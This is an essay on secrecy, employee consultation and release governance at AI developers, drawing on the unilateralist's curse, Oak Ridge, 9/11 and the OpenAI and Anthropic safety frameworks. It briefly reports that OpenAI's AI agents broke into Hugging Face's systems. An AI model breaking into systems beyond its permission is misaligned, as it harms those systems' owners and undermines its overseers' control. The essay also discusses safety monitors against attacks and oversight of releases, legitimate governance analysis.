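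The effect is strong even in small groups. Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that someone goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. These figures rise as the true value gets closer to zero, because well-informed people are then more likely to misjudge whether the action is worthwhile.

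Disclosure fits the pattern well, since one person can do it and nobody can reverse it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was one of the best-kept scientific secrets until the late 1970s. Staff at the magazine The Progressive believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. A similar case at an AI developer might be a test result that would help other companies fix a weakness but also help attackers find it. If 50 employees have the result and each decides alone whether to publish it, the one most optimistic about publishing effectively decides for everyone.

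When members of a group pool their estimates on such questions, the average tends to become more accurate as the group grows. The danger comes from letting each person act on their own estimate, because the highest estimate is further above the truth in larger groups. Conversely, if every reviewer can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and the company will release too little.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to follow it. The members can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be impossible when the dispute is about whether to share that evidence. They can also correct for the curse privately, by asking what it means that no one else has acted and by demanding a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, the best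 threshold for acting is an estimated benefit of zero if only one person is able to act, 0.54 if two are, and 1 if four are. Finally, they can keep their own opinions but leave the action to a vote, an institution or one chosen person. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias, though it would not protect the group from that person's mistakes.

The obvious objection is that some people were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, because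 other pressures towards deference were so strong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that those pressures, such as loyalty, punishment and the wish to conform, are still strong, and that adding to them would be unwise in most areas.

A reader of that essay added that the model assumes everyone is judging the common good. Most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers described, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. Employees who own shares in an AI developer may be in a similar position when a disclosure would delay a launch. The curse is a good reason for an employee acting alone to doubt their judgement about publishing something dangerous, such as the details of a working attack. It is a weaker reason to keep quiet about a danger that the company is hiding, especially if the employee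 can report it to a regulator instead of the public.

### What secrecy cost at Oak Ridge and before 9/11

In the model so far, secrecy only reduces the number of reviewers. It can also make the remaining reviewers useless, because people who lack a key fact may have no chance of spotting the flaw.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a case from the wartime atomic bomb project. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were separating the explosive form of uranium for scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, because the Army wanted to keep all the information about the bomb at Los Alamos. When their measurements of the uranium kept coming out wrong, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified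 material the same way. They said they would, and had not considered that it might explode until he asked.

Army officials had considered the danger, but they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at causing fission, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a chain reaction and release deadly radiation. Recognizing the danger required both the physics known at Los Alamos and knowledge of the containers at Oak Ridge, so adding more people at either site would not have helped.

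When Feynman followed Segrè to Oak Ridge, he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after five minutes. The staff then formed groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

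Feynman was a gifted storyteller and told this one many years later, so the dialogue may be unreliable. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help engineers work out how to store material without setting off a chain reaction.

He also described a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. He had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising them, and they had begun to run several problems at once, so the explanation can't account for all of the speedup. But he said they invented some of the improvements themselves once they knew what the work was for.

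The Army was right to worry about spies. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was carrying secrets out of Los Alamos. But Fuchs worked there as a physicist and had access to the secrets himself, so keeping the Oak Ridge workers ignorant did nothing to stop him.

The 9/11 Commission found a similar failure among US agencies. In June 2001 FBI agents in New York met analysts from the CIA and FBI headquarters, who showed them surveillance photographs, including one of Khalid al Mihdhar. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and that his companion Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him about this, and he didn't volunteer it. He later explained that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York. He and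 Hazmi were both among the 9/11 hijackers.

An FBI analyst who had been at the New York meeting later reviewed the old cables in her free time. On 21 August she found the one about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and immediately saw why it mattered. The Commission thought that with more resources and a different approach, investigators might have found both men, but that they would also have needed luck.

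The 9/11 Commission objected to the "need to know" principle because it assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also noted that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. A security team at an AI developer could easily face the same incentive, since people notice a leak but may never find out that a colleague in another department could have caught a mistake if they had known about the work.

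While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that this version of need to know, called "information tenting", frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Neither report covers whether the practice caused anyone to miss a flaw, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

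After the 2001 attacks, the US government moved towards sharing information more widely. The military deliberately made its Secret network easy to use so that officers could download and move data quickly, as a Pentagon official explained in Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011). Then Chelsea Manning, an Army private, copied some 260,000 diplomatic cables and 90,000 intelligence reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, according to Senator Susan Collins's *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks* (2011). The government responded by restricting access. A former State Department official testified that this undid the benefits of the system, according to Reuters' *Manning undid part of secret US intelligence sharing* (2013). The harm from a leak, C, should therefore include the mistakes that an organisation will miss after it restricts access in response.

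Collins proposed giving people access according to their roles, requiring a supervisor's approval for anything else, and alerting supervisors to unusual downloads. She did not want to return to the old secrecy. She observed that her credit card company could spot an odd charge almost instantly, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under nine months. The 9/11 Commission had earlier suggested writing each report in its most shareable form, without the sources and methods, and letting readers request more detail through a system that records who asked. Both proposals limit how much one reader can take, so they reduce the damage from a leak without reducing the number of people who have access.

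## Consulting employees on strategy

After a company decides which employees may see a plan, it must also decide how much to involve them. It could explain the plan, invite comments, or let them help write it. Employees who are more involved usually need to know more.

### Forms of consultation

| Form | What participants do | What they have to be told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing | Read or listen, and perhaps ask questions | The decision, and whatever reasons the company chooses to give |
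| Surveying | Answer fixed questions | Only what the questions mention |
| Online idea contest | Post ideas, comment and vote for a few days or weeks | The problem in general terms, though they also see one another's answers |
| Structured dialogue | Discuss evidence and options in a group, often more than once | The evidence, the options and their drawbacks |
| Joint drafting | Write and edit the strategy itself | Nearly everything that goes into it, including the disputed parts |

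Informing employees counts as consultation only if they can respond, and it achieves little if nobody pays attention. Ortner, Brielmaier and colleagues argue in *How to Create Engaged Transparency Among Employees* that its success depends on accessibility, attention, applicability and authenticity. Roughly, employees have to be able to find the information, notice it, connect it to their own work and believe it. A 200-page safety report on the company intranet might meet only the first condition.

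A survey can reach thousands of people and reveal very little to them, but the company learns only about what it thought to ask. In an idea contest, participants choose what to raise, and someone has to read every submission. Seidl and colleagues report that IBM opened its 2006 Innovation Jam to about 150,000 people, including clients and employees' relatives, and received more than 46,000 ideas in two three-day sessions. At a minute per idea, one person would need about 19 working weeks to read them all.

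*Democratizing strategy* (Stieger, Matzler and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-week contest at a smaller firm, a medium-sized Austrian technology company that used crowdsourcing among its own staff. The article proposes five goals that a company can pursue this way. It presents a framework with one firm as its example, so it can't show how the firm would have done without the contest.

Participants usually learn more from structured dialogue, but fewer people can usually take part. Seidl and colleagues describe a series of workshops that brought together up to 40 people from 12 organisations over six years. Dialogue can also exhaust participants. Researchers found this risk at a small drinks company where everyone with a stake in the business, even outside distributors, could join an endless email conversation about strategy.

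### Who takes part when anyone can

The best-documented attempt at joint drafting was made by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that supports Wikipedia. From August 2009 to July 2010, it invited anyone to help write its strategy on a public wiki. Dobusch, Dobusch and Müller-Seitz (2017), in *Closing for the Benefit of Openness*, studied the process using 38 interviews, observation at conferences and the wiki's record of every edit.

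Participants made 842 proposals. Of the 9,299 people who registered, only a third edited anything, and 11 accounts made 42.5% of the edits. Two of those accounts were automated programs and two belonged to full-time facilitators. The two facilitators together made almost as many edits as the seven busiest volunteers. Taking part required good English and familiarity with wiki software. The organisers planned a task force on Africa but could not recruit any members.

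Seventeen Wikimedia task forces with 107 members then turned the proposals into recommendations. The foundation's officials and hired consultants condensed these into five priorities and wrote the final plan. One volunteer, who later joined the board, said that unpaid people could not keep pace with the consultants and that "this takes away your power." A board member disliked that the consultants wrote the plan away from the wiki and thought it could have been better.

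Dobusch and colleagues conclude that openness about the content of a strategy depends on fixed procedural rules, including who may take part and how. Wikimedia let each task force choose its own working methods, hoping this would attract more people. Most published little about their discussions, and some moved to conference calls that outsiders could not follow. Fixed rules would have excluded some people openly, but without them the process favoured whoever had the most time and the best connections.

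A developer that posted a release memo on an internal forum and invited comments could similarly expect to hear most from people with strong views and light workloads. To learn what the security team and customer support staff think, it would have to give them places in the discussion and time to prepare.

Inviting junior staff to work on strategy can also weaken middle managers. *How participation in strategy making undermines participation*, an article in the Journal of Management Studies, describes an international financial company whose chief executive invited employees to work on strategy and asked middle managers only to support them. The managers lost much of their own strategic role. At an AI developer, these managers might include the leader of a testing team, who knows better than any one tester how the results fit together.

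Some companies consult people on strategy mainly to influence how others see them. Gegenhuber and Dobusch (2017) studied new ventures that discussed strategy with insiders and outsiders on their blogs. Seidl and colleagues class the study as research on impression management, with legitimacy as the main effect, and report its finding that openness can change over a company's life cycle. A start-up that needs attention and goodwill has good reasons to discuss its plans, but it may have fewer reasons once it has secrets worth stealing. Staff who joined while the company was open about strategy may still expect to be consulted.

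### Measured effects and participants' impressions

Much of this research measures how much people participated, not whether their participation improved the strategy. Wikimedia received 842 proposals, but its strategy might have been just as good with 100 or none.

Older research on middle managers comes closer to measuring results. *Participation Research and Open Strategy*, by Vaara, Rantakari and Holstein, reviews several such studies. Andersen (2004) found that companies that gave middle managers freedom to take initiatives tended to perform better economically, and this seemed to work best where there was also a formal planning process. The link may partly run the other way, since success may lead a company to give its managers more freedom. Ketokivi and Castañer (2004) found that when employees took part in planning and then heard the outcome, they were less likely to pursue their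 own unit's goals at the expense of the company's. This effect would be useful to an AI developer whose product and safety teams had conflicting goals.

Wooldridge and Floyd (1990) found that involving middle managers could produce better strategy, but that the managers did not necessarily feel committed to it. This is awkward for advocates of Open Strategy, who promise commitment as one of its main benefits. Researchers are still studying the question. A University of Innsbruck publication list includes a 2024 conference paper by Ortner, Stoiber and Hautz, *Creating commitment?*, on the effects of including employees.

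Other findings concern how people felt. In one study that Vaara and colleagues describe, middle managers found strategy discussions energising if they could dominate or at least help to determine part of the conversation. The Wikimedia volunteer who felt powerless is another example. Interviews are a good way to learn about morale, which matters to a company that relies on a few hundred specialists. But enjoying a consultation does not make someone better able to judge whether it improved the decision.

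AI developers could collect better evidence than most companies because they release models often. A company that rewrites its strategy every five years would need a century to test predictions about 20 strategies. Before each launch, an AI developer could ask its executives and everyone else it consults to write down the probability that it will have to withdraw or restrict the model within 30 days. After 20 launches, it could see whether the wider group had predicted these outcomes more accurately than the executives.

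### Five dilemmas in one release decision

Hautz and colleagues identify five dilemmas in Open Strategy, which they call process, commitment, disclosure, empowerment and escalation. All five can arise in a single release. In the made-up memo from earlier, the company could launch a model on 12 May with a monitor that stopped 94% of test attacks, or fix the monitor first and launch on 26 May. Suppose it sends the redacted memo to 60 employees and asks whether to wait.

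The process dilemma is that wider participation brings in more ideas but reduces speed and control. If the company allows a week for replies and the engineers wait for them before starting on the fix, the launch with a repaired monitor slips to 2 June. The company can avoid this delay by having the engineers start immediately, since both managers in the memo want the fix. Control is harder to keep, because some of the 60 will want to discuss whether the company should be selling this model at all.

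Taking part in a decision can make people more committed to it, but it can also frustrate them if they expected more influence than they had. Suppose 45 of the 60 employees consulted want to wait, and the company launches on 12 May anyway. The engineers who have to watch for missed attacks may already have had private doubts. If the company shares the result, they will know that most of their colleagues agree with them and that management went ahead regardless.

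Disclosing a strategy helps people understand it, but it also helps competitors. Even with the redactions, the memo's 60 readers learn that the launch date is in doubt. The company could have asked a more general question months earlier, such as what share of test attacks a monitor should stop before any release. Employees could have answered that without knowing a date, and before anyone had a launch to defend. But their answer might not have fit the eventual case. They might have said 90% without imagining that most of the missed attacks would share one cause.

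Empowerment gives people influence, but also extra work and responsibility. Brielmaier and Friesl (2023) describe participation in open strategy as a contest for attention. A release is a bad time for such a contest because the people who understand the monitor best should be repairing it. An engineer who advised launching and then sees an attack get through may also feel responsible for a choice the executives made, and the executives may welcome sharing the responsibility.

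Finally, openness tends to escalate. Employees who were consulted about the May release will expect to be consulted about the next one. If that model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the company could show the evidence to very few people, and refusing to consult the rest would look like concealment even if the reason was sound. The company can reduce this problem by announcing before the first consultation which kinds of decision it will and won't open to employees, although it won't yet know what the next model can do.

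### Consulted, then ignored

Companies often begin a consultation well but then do nothing with the answers. Vaara and colleagues call this "window-dressing" or "open-washing". They note that participants may see their role as ceremonial if their ideas appear in neither the final documents nor the decisions. They add that wide participation creates expectations, which a company disappoints when it acts against the advice. *Open strategy and traditional workplace democracy* (2026) makes the related criticism that Open Strategy concentrates on inviting many voices and often neglects to give them influence.

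Wikimedia's process shows how hard this can be to detect. Some participants wanted Wikipedia to stay free of commercial interests, while one proposed letting companies buy articles at a fixed price. The finance task force recommended putting more resources into raising donations and did not address the dispute. Later, a page on the wiki linked the five emerging priorities to nearly all of the task forces, which gave the impression that most of the ideas had survived. But the priorities had titles such as "Strengthen the community", which could cover almost any proposal. Wikimedia published nothing about how its leaders chose among the recommendations.

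A company can take employees' advice seriously and still reject all of it. If it answers their main objection, employees can tell that they weren't ignored. After the vote of 45 to 15, for example, the company could write: "Most of you wanted to wait. We are launching on 12 May because customers won't have the cybersecurity functions, and we will pause new sign-ups if the monitor misses a real attack." This reply reveals almost nothing that wasn't already in the memo, and it makes a commitment that employees can check.

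Leaving employees' comments unanswered takes less work at first, but employees who get no answer may stop replying or start writing what they think managers want to read. The second reaction is worse because the company will mistake it for agreement. As discussed earlier, being ignored may also make people more likely to leak.

### What staff at AI companies have done

The largest public intervention by AI company staff so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released on 28 July. Its signers warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development.

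The statement described in Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) had 1,134 signatures on its first day. Its website later showed 1,171, and the blogger Willison counted 1,324. Three former OpenAI employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signers were from OpenAI. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

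The signers were a minority of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that put signatures at 9.8% of the number of employees on LinkedIn at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been cautious, or never seen the statement. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, so nearly a quarter withheld their names even though their leaders supported the cause.

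OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the statement, which makes it doubtful that it was participation in company strategy. Anthropic pointed out that its research from the previous month had identified the need for such tools. One OpenAI signer wrote that the company had already said decisions about pace should be made democratically and not left to individual developers. The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, did ask developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily without waiting for the government, but his request appears among the personal comments and not in the statement.

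The wording probably helped attract signatures. One signer from OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow down to survive, while another wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Both could sign because the statement called only for the option. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thought that a blunter text would have lost signers and that keeping them justified the milder wording. Wikimedia's broad priorities won agreement in much the same way, by leaving out points of disagreement.

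The statement may also have influenced the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to mounting concern of the kind the statement expressed. But a security breach is at least as likely a cause. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by 30 July that this breach forced the company to pause its training. That was only two days after the statement came out, so the statement probably had little influence on OpenAI's pause.

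So the statement looks mainly like lobbying for something the companies already favoured. Employees may have had more influence earlier, through their ordinary work. Korbak and colleagues write that Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's programme on formal arguments that its systems are safe, coined the term "pacing", which the statement made popular. If so, OpenAI's leaders endorsed an idea that had come from an employee, and the public letter was the last step in that process.

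Staff have also put pressure on their own leaders. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They were trying to shape company strategy by asking executives to turn down a powerful customer. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, at least 725 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). He was back within days. A threat of mass resignation gives employees more power than any consultation, but it is only useful when nearly all of them agree.

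Companies rarely publish their internal discussions, so outsiders know much more about these letters than about meetings at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Korbak and colleagues give a partial view of OpenAI, writing that staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, that Tomek Korbak co-authored the company's safety strategy, and that Mikita Balesni discussed possible commitments between companies with board members and senior executives. These practices resemble structured dialogue and joint drafting among a few specialists. However, all three wrote just after OpenAI had dismissed them, to defend their conduct and the culture they remembered, and OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals.

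### Consultation under threat of espionage

The studies' findings about people's behaviour should apply to AI developers. Whether or not a foreign state is interested in the company, a few participants will probably dominate, summaries will leave out disagreements, and busy people will skip the reading.

The tools are harder to copy. Anyone on the internet could read Wikimedia's proposals, and IBM's jam admitted clients and family members. Even in a contest restricted to staff, the answers can be more dangerous than the question, which these organisations had less reason to worry about. Suppose that a developer asks 2,000 employees to name the biggest gap in its safeguards. The question reveals nothing, but the replies would form a list of gaps, ranked by votes and stored in one place. Anyone who stole a single employee's password could read the whole list. The company could show replies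 about security only to a small team, but then other participants couldn't correct or build on them.

An employee secretly working for a rival or a foreign government could also take part, and could argue for an earlier launch or a weaker safeguard without stealing anything. At Wikimedia, nine people and two programs made more than two-fifths of the edits, so a few determined participants can have a large effect on an open process. Requiring real names would make this riskier for a spy, but it would also discourage honest critics. The anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many employees care about being able to stay anonymous.

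The closest comparison is with the US Navy. Aten and Thomas (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Strategizing*, studied a division with more than 13,000 staff that develops and tests naval aircraft systems, which makes it an obvious target for foreign intelligence. They compared two rounds of planning. In the first, senior leaders met behind closed doors. As one interviewee put it, "You see the smoke and then a new pope." In the second, people posted ideas in an online game and developed them into action plans. Seidl and colleagues add that academics and industry partners could take part, and that the staff who ran the game influenced it behind the scenes.

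Aten and Thomas found that the game made strategy-making more inclusive and produced more divergent ideas. They relied on the game's records and on interviews with three people who had helped to run or design it, and who might be expected to view it favourably. They studied how the technology changed strategy-making and did not test its security. But their study shows that the Navy, which has a strong habit of controlling information, was willing to consult outsiders on its strategy. Some of that planning looked as far ahead as 2030. A foreign intelligence service could do less with ideas for 2030 than with a memo about next week's release, so the Navy's example supports wide consultation on long-term direction more than on a particular launch.

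## Fixing who decides, who advises and who can object

A company can settle who makes the final decision before any particular launch is at stake. Frontier developers do this mainly in their safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that it was not clear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is one of the more explicit.

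### How OpenAI assigns a release decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the ways it could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or proposes different conditions or stronger safeguards.

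The recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without hearing from the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decision when one is needed. A member who holds up a launch the chief executive wants therefore depends on him for reappointment.

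There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since it makes one person answerable and avoids giving every adviser a veto. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, so any independent check has to come from above him. The framework gives that job to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision.

Employees outside this process may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But they have to know there is something to request, and the framework sets no deadline, so a summary could arrive after the launch. In April 2025 a former employee, describing the period before the current framework, told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never tell what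 the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises. OpenAI could make the right to request a summary more useful by sending the summary to all staff a few days before each decision.

The people who prepare the evidence have also changed. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, while OpenAI says the team remains. Putting research and safety under one executive could speed up repairs to a model, but it also lets that executive settle disagreements between the two before the Safety Advisory Group hears about them.

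The role of OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council is less clear. When Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company after their dismissal in October 2026, they addressed the council alongside the two safety committees and described all three as responsible for overseeing safety. Neither of OpenAI's two published frameworks gives the council a role in release decisions.

### Astra's route to release

GPT-6 Astra strained the framework more than any earlier model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

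The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't include that standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on 18 August and said that it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run ten days later and released Astra, by then rated Critical, in early September. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the company had classified the model and resumed training without first updating the framework, and said that it was improvising its safeguards.

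OpenAI did pause, and it described Astra's safeguards publicly before the launch. The pause is evidence that the framework affects what the company does. But OpenAI worked out what "Critical" required when it already had a finished model to sell, which writing the rules in advance should prevent.

Outsiders can learn when these decisions were made more easily than why. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may shorten or redact that account, and the framework requires only an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. If the group advised against a launch and the chief executive overruled it, the public might never know. OpenAI could disclose after each release whether its leadership followed the group's recommendation without revealing anything useful to a thief.

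### The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that builds the models. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that oversight by Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was a key part of the agreements with both states.

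According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release. Kolter sits only on the non-profit's board but may observe the company's meetings.

The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is stronger evidence than a framework or a press release because he was under oath. However, the critics note that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

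Not For Private Gain's authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Even so, they did not rate OpenAI as clearly in breach of any of the 20 commitments they assessed in September 2026. They rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", usually because they had no public evidence either way. Three were potentially noncompliant, one was partially compliant and three were too early or too unclear to judge. These are some of the ratings that bear on release decisions:

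| Commitment | Rating | Critics' reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
| The committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve company actions | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
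| The company gives the non-profit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff dedicated to oversight |
| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several have business ties to OpenAI or its industry |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the non-profit's board | To be determined | No appointment yet |

The reason in the first row is weak. A security failure shows that someone made a bad decision, but directors can make bad decisions while thinking only of the mission. The complaint about staff is more serious, because the committee's members are part-time directors who, without employees of their own, depend on the company they oversee for information about it. The chair of both boards, Bret Taylor, testified that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that ensures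 safety.

OpenAI soon dealt with the last row. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to the Foundation's board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second separate director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk enough. His appointment gives the committee a member who can question a technical report, though he also advises the US government and will still need someone to bring him the facts.

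The critics also worry about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain, and OpenAI has designated this document as that framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. It lacks the older framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level, but it applies to smaller disasters. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document refers readers to an appendix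 of the old one for details of who decides on deployment, and it is unclear whether that reference would let California enforce the appendix.

### Anthropic's policy and its Trust

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, from 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model could go ahead. The officer was in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, held the role, so both decision-makers were senior executives with a stake in the company's success. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

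The policy offered staff outside the safety teams more information than OpenAI's did. Anthropic committed to sharing redacted summaries of its capability and safeguards reports with ordinary employees without their having to ask. A smaller group would receive nearly complete versions so they could point out technical safety problems. The two executives also had to show their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

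The Trust is a small body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually elect a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's committee can stop a particular release, while the Trust's main power is to choose directors who might stop one. This is slow when a launch is days away, but it gives the trustees more long-term influence than the committee has over who runs the company.

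In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped its unilateral commitment not to train more powerful models unless it had the required safeguards. Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version also commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

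Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by one careful developer could leave the lead to a less careful one. But that was equally true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and people outside the company had relied on the promise. TIME reported that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read an early draft, so Anthropic consulted at least one outsider. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. So the two executives whom the promise most constrained could propose removing it, and the Trust had to be consulted but had no veto.

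### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind (2025) describes version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it updated to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The framework includes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but leaves them to the "appropriate" governance body within Google. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind. Readers can tell that somebody reviews the evidence, but not who would have the final say if a safety council and a product executive disagreed.

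The table compares the decision roles in the 2025 versions of six frameworks. Anthropic has since replaced its version, and Google DeepMind has updated its own.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule | What other staff see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board; under the 2025 agreements, also its safety committee | A summary, on request |
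| Anthropic | Internal and sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, which hears before the decision takes effect | Redacted summaries; more for a smaller group |
| Google DeepMind | Governance councils | The "appropriate" governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
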